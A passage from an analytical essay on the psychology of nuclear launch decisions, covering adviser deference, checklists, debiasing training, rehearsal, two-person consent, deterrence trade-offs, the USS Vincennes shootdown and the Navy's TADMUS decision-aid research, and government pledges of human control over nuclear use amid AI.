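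A simpler way to reduce deference would be for advisers to write down their assessments before the most senior person speaks, or for the junior ones to speak first. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests considering the methods of professional facilitators, who test assumptions and draw out information that only one member has. A staff could do all of this in a crisis lasting days. But on a ten-minute call, five advisers speaking for one minute each would use half the time, so there would be time for only about one dissenter to speak for one minute.

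Some commanders also worry about open argument. Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, wrote that national cohesion might depend on keeping any debate over nuclear use from the public and the crews who must carry out the order. Crews who knew that the president's advisers had disagreed might hesitate. Advisers who dissent inside a closed conference avoid most of this risk, provided nobody leaks the disagreement.

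### Checklists and training

People under stress forget steps they know well. A checklist is meant to prevent this and takes seconds to use. The best evidence comes from surgery. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams work through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, some with crisis checklists and some without. The teams missed 6 percent of lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them.

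Checklists have had less impressive results in routine use. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths before and after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some hospitals may not have used the checklist properly, and a before-and-after comparison does not show which ones did.

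The surgical teams also knew which steps save lives, but no comparable list exists for deciding whether to launch. A nuclear checklist would be better justified if it were limited to questions of fact: whether a second kind of sensor has confirmed the attack, whether the command posts are receiving the same numbers, and which forces would survive if the president waited. It could also include a check that someone has mentioned the option not to launch.

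Training people to resist a bias is harder than reminding them of a step in a procedure. The fundamental attribution error, for example, is the habit of explaining others' behavior by their character instead of their situation. *Willing to War* (Hodder, 2007) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on an experiment that made people more aware of this bias but found that it grew stronger.

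Practice with feedback seems to reduce bias more than awareness does. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested an educational game and a video on six biases, including the fundamental attribution error. The game showed players their own biased answers and gave them further practice. It reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months or more later. The video initially reduced bias by about 19 percent, and its effects also lasted. Both results come from tests that resembled the training. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) later gave similar training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after they worked on an unannounced business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students trained beforehand were less likely to pick the poor choice that fitted their first hypothesis. This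 is the closest that debiasing research has come to a real launch decision, but it was a classroom exercise and the students were not frightened.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal makes the decision to use nuclear weapons less unfamiliar to a president. In *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Slovic and McDermott (2023) describe decision making as a skill that requires training and practice, and say that presidents get no such training. The officers on the emergency call, by contrast, have drilled it many times. In 1975 the Federation of American Scientists imagined a war in which the generals, but not the president, had seen the war games and knew how often limited nuclear strikes escalated.

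Slovic and Lin want the actual decision-makers, not stand-ins, to take part in exercises. Their example is Proud Prophet, an American exercise that used real war plans and ran for a couple of weeks in June 1983. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played in person. The game ended in a global nuclear war, and the administration's talk about nuclear weapons then became much less bellicose. The exercise may have contributed to the change, but a single case cannot show how much, and much else happened in 1983.

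If nine drills in ten contain a real attack, a president could learn to expect one when the phone rings, although every such alarm in history has been false. Some drills should end with the discovery that there was no attack, and some should end without an answer. McDermott's model is the weather forecaster, who predicts rain, soon finds out whether it rained, and adjusts. A president could likewise state how likely an attack seems at each stage of a drill and compare those estimates with the facts afterwards. Because the attacks would be invented, this feedback could improve the habit of revising estimates but could not establish the true base rate.

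### Settling the trade-offs in advance

Even a well-rehearsed president may reach a crisis without having decided what matters most. *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises* (Keeney, Gregory and Slovic, 2025) argues that governments in a crisis often rely on brief discussions and past experience, which leave out important parts of the problem and lead to worse choices. It recommends that officials prepare the structure of the decision beforehand.

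Planners first identify the main dimensions of the decisions they may face, then state their objectives and create alternatives that might achieve them. In a real crisis, this framework lets them move quickly to a detailed analysis before they act. As is usual in decision analysis, they estimate how each alternative would affect each objective, then decide how much of one objective to give up for another. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are not new. Their case studies show how the approach works but do not show that it improves results.

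In a hypothetical case, an enemy losing a conventional war over an ally's province fires one nuclear weapon at a naval force. No missiles are on the way, and the president has three days to decide.

A year before this crisis, the planners identify what could vary between versions of it, such as whether the shot was authorized and whether the enemy has more weapons ready. They also ask the president for objectives, and the president names three: prevent another nuclear attack, keep civilian deaths low and hold the province. A plan that began with the list of targets might never have mentioned civilian deaths. The planners then create three alternatives and estimate the consequences of each.

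| Alternative | Civilians killed by the strike | Chance of another enemy nuclear attack | Chance of holding the province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on the launching base | 20,000 | 40% | 80% |
| Conventional strike on the same base | 500 | 25% | 70% |
| Ultimatum without a strike | 0 | 30% | 50% |

If another enemy attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths are

nuclear strike: 20,000 + 0.40 × 100,000 = 60,000

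conventional strike: 500 + 0.25 × 100,000 = 25,500

ultimatum: 0 + 0.30 × 100,000 = 30,000

The conventional strike would lead to fewer expected deaths than the ultimatum and a better chance of holding the province, so the ultimatum can be ruled out. Compared with the conventional strike, the nuclear strike would raise the chance of holding the province by 10 percentage points but add 34,500 expected deaths. Choosing it makes sense only if holding the province is worth at least 34,500 / 0.10, or 345,000 lives. The president can calmly decide whether it is worth that many a year in advance, but might never consider the question after the attack, with dead sailors on television.

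The calculation also shows that the most important estimate is the chance of another enemy attack after a nuclear strike. The nuclear strike would lead to fewer deaths than the conventional one if it reduced that chance below 5.5 percent. Advisers who favor it should therefore explain why it would frighten the enemy that much, and intelligence staff should look for evidence on that point first.

One danger of advance planning is that staff work can settle a decision before the leader considers it, as it largely did for Truman. Existing war plans already set out the alternatives in detail, but they do not record how the president would trade one goal against another. The method adds something only if the president makes those trade-offs personally. The crisis will also differ from the plan, so the staff should write down which facts would make them start again.

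A president deciding whether to launch under attack has no time to work through a table like this, but could settle the trade-off behind it in advance. The president could spend a month considering how much worse a false launch would be than a missed attack, then tell the warning staff how much evidence a launch would therefore require. In practice, that might mean deciding never to launch on a warning alone.

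### Whether better process brings better outcomes

In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tried to measure the value of good procedure by studying how presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. For each crisis, they counted how many of seven symptoms of defective decision making appeared, such as overlooking major alternatives, failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice, and making no plans in case it failed. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse, with a correlation of about 0.6 on each measure. With only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

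The comparison cannot show that good procedure caused the better outcomes. Presidents may find it easier to consult widely and weigh alternatives in easier crises. Historians who know that a crisis ended well may also describe the deliberations more favorably. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented case in the study, and found from newer evidence that the study's sources on it were incomplete. He questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. If the coding of this case is doubtful, the coding of the less documented cases is no more trustworthy.

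Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They scored the process from case histories, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. The group's structure and the way it handled information were significantly related to outcomes for both national interests and international conflict. The circumstances the group faced mattered very little. That is encouraging, because a government can change its procedures more easily than its circumstances. But a decision made with ten minutes' warning is far more extreme than any in the sample.

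These findings are more compatible with Kertzer's experiments than they first appear, because the two sets of research made different comparisons. Kertzer's team compared groups with individuals and found that meeting as a group did not by itself reduce three biases. The historical studies compared groups that worked carefully with groups that did not. Together, they suggest that a president should worry less about how many people are on the call than about whether they examine alternatives and look for contrary evidence. The historical evidence is correlational and applies best to crises that unfold over days.

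### Planned delay

Delay allows anger to fade and more evidence to arrive. Slovic and colleagues call for deliberate "friction" in the process, and Slovic and Lin consider time pressure the greatest distortion. They attribute that pressure mainly to the possibility that a president might want to launch under attack. A president who gave up that option in advance would gain far more time than any faster computer could provide.

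A useful rule requiring a pause would say what has to happen during it, for example that data arrive from a second sensor, that someone tries to reach the enemy's leader, or that the staff prepares a non-nuclear response. Otherwise, a president who spends an hour with the same angry advisers and the same briefing may only become more certain. Delay could also make escalation more likely in a war that is going badly, because losses mount while the president waits, and people who are losing take greater risks.

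### A second person's consent

Missile crews already work under a two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to take part in launching a weapon. It protects against madness, treachery or error by one officer. The crew also checks that the order is genuine. Time's *Living with Mega Death* describes bomber pilots comparing the message letter by letter with a sealed authenticator and proceeding if the two match. Neither procedure tests whether the president has made a good decision.

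Some proposals would also divide authority over the decision itself. Slovic and Lin suggest that a launch could require the agreement of two or more people, such as the president and the defense secretary. This is meant to stop a rash, deluded or badly mistaken president, whom a dissenter can only try to persuade.

The protection gained by requiring a second person's agreement depends on how independently that person judges. In a hypothetical case, a president would wrongly order a launch in 10 percent of serious false alarms, and a defense secretary, judging alone, would do the same. If they judge independently, both would agree to a mistaken launch in 1 percent of these alarms. If the secretary goes along with the president nine times out of ten and judges independently otherwise, the figure is 9.1 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent for the president alone.

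A defense secretary who must approve a president's nuclear order is likely to defer, because the president can dismiss the secretary. The president cannot fire the vice president, who would be a more independent choice but might still defer. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* summarizes a survey in which people more readily supported a nuclear attack when the president had made the decision than when it was their own. An official who must approve a president's order is in much the same position as people responding to a decision the president has made. Asking for the official's judgment before revealing the president's would help.

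The law would need to change as well. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) notes that the statute puts the defense secretary in the chain of command between the president and the commanders "unless the president directs otherwise", and suggests that this exception explains how the launch procedure can skip the secretary. Officials have sometimes improvised a check instead. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before carrying out an unusual order from the White House. Such a check has no clear legal force, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have followed his instruction.

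### Fisher's volunteer

In 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation expert, proposed an obstacle to using nuclear weapons. A volunteer with the nuclear codes in a capsule near his heart would accompany the president, carrying a butcher knife, and the president would have to kill him before using the weapons. In the passage, which Farber (2017) circulated in *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981*, Fisher says he wanted to address the president's distance from the victims.

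Fisher's friends at the Pentagon objected that killing someone would distort the president's judgment and that he might never launch. This objection implies that a president's judgment is undistorted when he decides to kill millions from a distance. Psychic numbing may partly explain why a president might refuse to kill one innocent person but order the deaths of a million.

The objection is still a good reason not to use the idea as a real procedure. The president would learn nothing from the killing about whether the attack is real or whether a strike would save lives. Having to kill someone would stop a squeamish leader who had sound reasons to retaliate, and might not stop a brutal leader with bad ones. The two choices can also differ for reasons other than numbing, because many people feel a special horror at killing with their own hands, however many people die.

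Slovic and Lin suggest a milder version, in which a senior adviser is responsible for presenting the human consequences to the group. A survey summarized by World BEYOND War gives this some support, since specific, vivid information about the harm made Americans less willing to back nuclear use. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation had the same effect, so concern for foreign victims may be only part of what such an adviser would raise. But World BEYOND War campaigns against all war, and the respondents were members of the public who faced no incoming missiles.

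### Whether delay or shared authority would weaken deterrence

Critics of these reforms argue that nuclear weapons prevent attacks because enemies expect a fast and certain response. They say a delay or a second signature would make the response slower and less certain. Weapons might be lost while leaders waited, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to attack. Each step of this argument needs separate examination, and none applies to checklists, rehearsal or advance planning, which could make a response faster.

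Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation, but it does not obviously require retaliation within minutes, because an attacker would still lose its cities if the response came a week later. Speed matters if waiting would remove the ability to respond, so the need for it depends on what would survive the first attack.

Silo-based missiles might not survive an attack. To take invented figures, if a country lost all of them but still had eight submarines at sea with 80 warheads each, its attacker would face 640 warheads. Few leaders would want to face that. The country would have lost some military options, particularly against targets that its submarines cannot strike well. That loss matters to the decision, but it is much smaller than the loss of the whole deterrent.

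The command system is a more serious weakness, because submarines cannot retaliate if nobody is left to send the order. Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought a president would find every American posture highly unstable in a crisis, including retaliation after an attack. He wanted the United States to give up first use and launch under attack, but also to make its command system survivable. A Hudson Institute study that is more sympathetic to deterrence reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that better missile defense and more survivable command links could create a credible option of riding out an attack (absorbing it before responding), "arguably for the first time in decades". That would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch without significantly weakening deterrence. The argument also implies that riding out an attack is not yet a safe assumption, which supports the critics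 for now.

Requiring a second signature from one particular person would make this weakness worse. If that person had an 80 percent chance of surviving and being reachable, the country would be unable to respond one time in five, even with the president alive. If any one of three such people could consent, the failure rate would fall below 1 percent, provided their chances were independent, which they would not be if all three were in the same building.

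Limiting the rule to first use removes most of the difficulty. No incoming warheads are about to destroy the weapons, so a few hours of consultation usually does no harm. The exception is when a president believes an enemy is about to fire and wants to strike first, which is also when a false belief would do the most damage. The rule might still weaken deterrence, because allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion might doubt that two officials would agree to it, and so might an invader. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be.

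If such a rule exempts "retaliation" and counts a warning as an attack, it exempts every false alarm. A president who launches because of a faulty circuit starts a war while believing that he is retaliating. To prevent that mistake, the rule would have to require a second person's consent until a nuclear weapon had exploded. This brings back the problem of the silos, and a country can accept the rule only if it is willing to lose them.

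Even if these reforms weaken deterrence somewhat, they could be worthwhile. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would do equal harm, a reform that cuts the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by 1 in 10,000 is worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of an attack by more than that. Both numbers are guesses, and people who disagree about the reforms usually disagree about these estimates. The balance also differs between countries. A state with a few missiles at known sites and one vulnerable headquarters could lose its whole deterrent while it waited for a second opinion, so its leaders have much better grounds for objecting that the reforms weaken deterrence than the leaders of a country with submarines at sea.

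## What psychologists contribute to command design

Psychologists have had more influence on the people who handle nuclear weapons than on the leaders who would order their use. It is established practice for psychologists to help armed forces screen personnel, design displays and tasks, and train teams, but their work on the leader's own decision is still almost entirely proposals. It is not publicly known how far psychologists have shaped the displays and drills in today's nuclear warning centers, so the best evidence of what they can do comes from a warship.

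### Screening people

The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain or launch nuclear weapons. A certifying official reviews each person's medical, mental-health and security records before approving them for nuclear duty. Supervisors and colleagues must report later signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, and the official can then suspend the person.

Screening can catch people who are visibly unwell, but it is poor at identifying the rare person who would do something catastrophic. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 people, it would flag about 51, of whom about 50 would be harmless. A missile force can spare those 50 people for other duties, and the two-person rule offers some protection against anyone the test misses.

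The president does not go through this program. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

In *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, McDermott proposes extending screening to would-be leaders, testing them for narcissism, psychopathy and paranoia and barring those who exceed a threshold. She thinks this would be the most effective reform but that it will not happen. Even a fairly accurate test would bar some healthy candidates, and whoever set the threshold would gain power over elections. McDermott also says the world's main leaders all have such disorders, though she is diagnosing them from a distance.

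### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about seven minutes after the first radar contact and about four minutes after Captain William Rogers learned of a possible threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's data tapes let his team compare what the equipment showed with what the crew believed.

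The crew had reason to expect an attack. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault around the Fourth of July. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labeled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

Another operator then saw a military identification code and announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner on his screen but left his identification equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code came from something else, probably a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded only a code of the type civilian aircraft use.

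In the last minute or so, a petty officer who relayed information about aircraft began calling out that the plane was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it never stopped climbing, and was at about 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The captain's chief adviser on air threats could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he repeated the report without looking. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it.

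Because the testimony and the tapes disagreed sharply, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the data to the story he already believes. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft descend. McDermott describes a related bias, the illusion of validity, in which a coherent story makes an event seem more likely than it is.

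Fogarty concluded only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". He also thought the petty officer might have mixed up altitude and range. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, offers another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him it was descending at 450 knots.

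Fogarty's own timeline gives this some support. It places track 4474 about 110 miles away at 448 knots shortly before the missiles were fired. The ship's report after the shootdown gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes show no more than about 385. If Cox is right, a display that warned of reused track numbers would have helped more than a calmer crew. Both explanations could be true, because a crew expecting an attack had little reason to question a report of one.

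The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that specialists aboard correctly recognized its commercial code, and the frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. This suggests that expectation mattered on Vincennes, although the comparison is imperfect because Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it. According to Cox, Carlson did not share his assessment with Vincennes because he assumed that its superior radar gave its crew a better picture.

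### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis showed that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian-type code. But military aircraft can send that code too, and the radar operators could not tell a large plane from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so people had to do this themselves. A later study of automation bias by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, goes further than this evidence. The study states that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff.

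The correction changes what we can learn about AI from the case. The crew overlooked or misread data that should have made them doubt the plane was an attacking fighter, but they did not overrule a machine that had identified it as an airliner. A better display could have made the climb obvious, though it would not have identified the plane.

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the plane was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

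Psychology also cannot explain everything that went wrong. Cox reports that after gunboats fired near its helicopter, Vincennes entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and that some other officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. The research on stress addresses the last seven minutes, but earlier decisions had put the ship in a gunfight beneath an air route.

The Vincennes case applies most directly to nuclear warning officers, who also summarize data for a leader who cannot see it. They might all repeat one person's mistake, as the Vincennes crew may have done. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. But this was one accident on a ship already in combat, so it cannot show how often warning officers would make such errors.

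### The Navy's research program

Fogarty recommended research on stress in ships with sophisticated command systems, and Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program that studied why people make errors under stress and how displays and training could prevent them. TADMUS is the closest precedent for psychologists redesigning a command process.

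The researchers put naval teams through simulated air threats in a laboratory version of a ship's combat center. They varied the workload and the ambiguity of the aircraft, recorded what each person did, and looked for patterns in the errors. Most were errors of omission, such as failing to take defensive measures or to follow the rules of engagement. Teams also overlooked important aircraft. A related study found that experienced naval personnel showed several familiar biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe.

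Psychologists and experienced commanders then designed a decision aid for the captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes its six displays.

| Display | What it shows | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current position, speed and altitude, with clear labels | Data that is hard to read quickly |
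| Track history | A graph of changes in speed, altitude, course and range | Forgetting earlier readings |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful time for each planned action | Forgetting warnings or defensive steps |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions each view needs | Ignoring contrary evidence |
| Comparison to normal values | Which features fit a typical threat or non-threat | Matching an aircraft to the wrong pattern |
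| Priority list and alerts | All aircraft that need attention, in order | Overlooking an aircraft |

The track history display would have drawn the Iranian airliner's climb as a rising line. The basis for assessment display would have listed that climb as evidence against an attack and shown what the crew had to assume to dismiss it. The designers also let officers see the raw data, because officers who tried earlier versions wanted to check it before deciding to fire.

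*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of the prototype with eight expert teams, who used their existing displays either alone or with the new ones. With the new displays, teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant, but that does not show they were large.

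The program followed the Vincennes disaster, in which a crew took defensive action against a harmless plane, so more defensive action is also an odd measure of its success. The measure makes sense in scenarios where the threat is real and crews forget to respond, but a test for nuclear warning would also have to count how often crews correctly held back. A response manager for a president could be dangerous if it showed how many minutes were left to launch but not what the president could gain by waiting.

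The program's psychologists also trained teams. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognize when colleagues were under pressure and to pass on information before being asked. The trained teams improved and outperformed a control group. On the Vincennes, this kind of training might have encouraged someone to correct the false altitude without waiting to be asked.

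Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe plans to test the displays and the training together. Joint testing matters because people trained to rely on each other may look less at the screen, or the screen may lead them to rely less on each other. The displays and the training would both transfer more easily to a warning center, whose crews drill together, than to a conference call between a president and officers who may hardly know each other.

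### Proposals for the leader

Slovic, McDermott and Post lead much of the current work on the leader's decision. Slovic has spent about 60 years studying how people judge risk. McDermott is a political scientist who studied under Amos Tversky. Post is a former nuclear strike adviser, so the group has some inside knowledge of the process. Based on the survey experiments, they recommend fuller option menus. They also want leaders to practice the decision and have more time to make it.

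McDermott also suggests that, before deciding, leaders watch a one-minute film about the effects of nuclear weapons and answer questions about their central values, such as whether they want civilization to survive. She points to hospital checklists, which she says saved 100,000 lives within a year, but the Ontario results show no comparable effect.

A video might also push a leader toward a strike. In *Preventing Nuclear War*, a research plan for 2019 and 2020, Slovic proposed testing videos about the people a bomb would kill and videos about the families of troops it might save. He predicted that the first kind would reduce support for using the bomb and the second would increase it.

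Training against overconfidence has better support. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, found that a few minutes of training made national security officials better at judging how sure they should be. He tested estimates made in a classroom, so the result is more relevant to analysts preparing a briefing than to a president who has just heard that missiles are coming.

Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist at Columbia Business School, has worked on nuclear launch procedures with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. According to the Deccan Herald, the project's main recommendation is to require a second person's agreement. Cerf also wants the president to speak last, and suggests scanning presidents' brains to learn, for example, whether they decide better in the morning or when hungry.

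His own experiments have little to do with nuclear war. In one, people pretended to be merchants trading unfamiliar fruit. In another, people who bet on climate outcomes became more concerned about global warming. Asked about moving from such studies to advice on the fate of the world, Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, replied, "I don't think so." Many others had already argued for a second signature on different grounds, so the case for it does not depend on the fruit experiment, but the case for brain scans has no comparable support.

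Cerf has also said that presidents receive no training in decision-making. Slovic agrees, but only "to our knowledge". He adds that a senior commander described a president whom officials deliberately kept out of exercises so that an adversary could not learn how he was likely to decide. Presidents do learn something about the process. They are briefed on launch procedures, and in 1982 Ronald Reagan watched part of a nuclear exercise in which a former secretary of state played the president. But they probably get no systematic practice in weighing evidence and options, although outsiders cannot rule out private training.

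### Bias and expert intuition

Psychologists disagree about how much to trust experienced people's judgment. Research on bias, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, supports formal methods and checks on intuition. Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and military officers at work and found that they often made good decisions quickly without comparing options. In his account, an expert recognizes a situation as a familiar type, thinks of an action that usually works, imagines how it would go, and acts if no problem appears.

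One of Klein's cases closely resembles Vincennes. During the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, an air-defense officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, had about 90 seconds to decide whether a radar blip was an American aircraft or an Iraqi missile. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, ordered his crew to shoot it down, and was right, but could not explain how he had known. Klein concluded that because the missile flew lower than aircraft, it had first appeared on the radar farther from the coast, and that Riley had sensed the difference.

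Riley had watched many American aircraft return along that route, so he could notice when a missile didn't fit the usual pattern. The Vincennes crew thought they recognized an attack, but probably none of them had seen one like it before. Fogarty's team found no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships. Both crews acted on a strong feeling of recognition, but they could not judge from its strength whether it was sound.

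The Navy's display designers drew on both schools. They based the track history on Klein's model so that officers could recognize a pattern at a glance, and they intended the basis-for-assessment display to counter bias when the pattern was unclear.

After several years of trying to settle their differences, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. The judgments involved in nuclear command meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

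| Judgment | Are there regular cues? | Has the person had practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this object a missile? | Mostly | Yes, from tests and space launches |
| Is this warning a known kind of fault? | Often | Yes, from drills and past false alarms |
| Does the enemy intend to attack? | Few reliable ones | Very little |
| Should the president launch? | Unknown | None from real cases |

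An experienced officer's sense that a radar track looks odd deserves attention even if the officer can't explain it, but a sense that the enemy has decided on war deserves much less. Neither officers nor software can learn to recognize an attack from past alarms, because all those alarms were false.

Petrov's "funny feeling" in 1983 did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition either, since he had never seen a real attack. His reasoning that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles is a better reason to admire his judgment. Exercises can build good habits in a president, such as asking for missing evidence, but they cannot teach a president reliable intuition about whether to launch, so the decision as a whole will probably never meet those conditions.

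### Do these findings belong in nuclear strategy?

A more basic criticism is that research on bias has little to offer nuclear strategy. Harrington and Downer, in *Homo Atomicus*, compare nuclear strategists with economists, who also build models around a rational actor. They argue that behavioral economics won acceptance partly because it showed that people err in consistent directions, which let economists keep their models and adjust the predictions.

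They argue that this works for economists because economists mostly care about averages. If most workers save too little, a better pension scheme can help even if nobody can predict what one worker will do. Nuclear strategists care about single decisions, any one of which could end in catastrophe. They also use rational models to work out what leaders ought to do, which doesn't change just because people tend to get it wrong. Finally, they argue that high stakes and expert advice make careless errors less likely, and that a state, unlike a person, has no brain that can be biased.

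Some critics of deterrence might argue that adding psychology to its models could give them undeserved credibility. A model that included loss aversion, for instance, might look more realistic, although nobody could check it against an actual nuclear war. This worry follows from what Harrington and Downer say about economics, but they do not apply it to deterrence theory. They even suggest that strategists might gain more from "doubling down" on rationality than from questioning it.

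Designing a command process is a different task from predicting whether deterrence will work. The rule for when to launch may stay the same whoever applies it, but a confusing display or an incomplete list of options can still stop a leader from following it. Harrington and Downer concede that psychology could show where people most need guidance. Their point about states is also weaker here, because in the United States one person decides whether to launch. They acknowledge that everything might have depended on Petrov's decision, and they recommend studying how bias works inside the organizations that pass warnings upward.

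The Vincennes case is good evidence against the claim about high stakes. The crew were trained, the captain knew that lives depended on his decision, and he held his fire when the plane reached the distance at which he had planned to shoot. They still made a disastrous mistake. Careful people can reason well from a false report, and high stakes don't help them find the error if they have no time to check it.

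But part of the criticism is valid. Survey averages cannot predict how a particular president will err, so a good procedure must help both a leader who is too eager to launch and one who dismisses a real warning. And a government should not keep a dangerous policy because it believes training has removed its leader's bias.

### Secrecy, access and unwilling leaders

TADMUS produced tested designs largely because the Navy gave its researchers experienced officers, realistic scenarios and a second-by-second record of an accident. Psychologists who study nuclear decisions usually work with volunteers and invented crises. Governments keep the real displays, briefings and exercise results secret, often for good reason, so outside researchers can't tell whether a proposed reform already exists or would fit the equipment.

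Secrecy about the leader is even harder to overcome. If officials kept a president out of exercises to hide his tendencies, they would be very unlikely to allow a brain scan. An adversary who knew that a president made bad decisions late at night could exploit this. The same concern applies to records of practice sessions, which would be most useful to psychologists if they showed exactly how the president went wrong.

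Insiders also resist outside advice. Harrington told the Deccan Herald that the boundaries of the nuclear debate are "extraordinarily well protected", and that changing launch procedures would take agreement among policy and military insiders, and probably "the right president". Former officials such as Post can help, and Cerf's project has interviewed a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency. Even with access, there is a risk that officials may not be able to tell good research from a confident presentation. Fischhoff warned that it is easy to sell such ideas "if you have enough bravado".

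Commanders can order duty officers to train, but a president has to agree to it. McDermott points out that authoritarian leaders often surround themselves with loyal people and blame others for their mistakes, so the leaders who most need practice may also be the least willing. A president who feared leaks or embarrassment might accept a private exercise with a few trusted advisers and no written record of his choices, and he might learn from it even though researchers would learn almost nothing.

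## What human control must mean in practice

Human control requires that people, not machines, make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they have a real ability to judge and refuse. When people worry about AI in nuclear command, governments point to the human decision-maker as the safeguard, even if that person is a president who avoids practice. Several governments have publicly promised that a person will decide, but they have said very little about whether that person will be able to judge or refuse.

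### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action. Britain also said in its 2022 defence AI strategy that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

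When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but the statement covers only the decision, not the information on which the decision depends.

| State | Public promise | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 policy review, 2022 joint paper, 2024 understanding with China | Yes, for "critical" actions |
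| Britain and France | 2022 joint paper | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| China | 2024 understanding with the United States | No |
| Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | No comparable national pledge | No |

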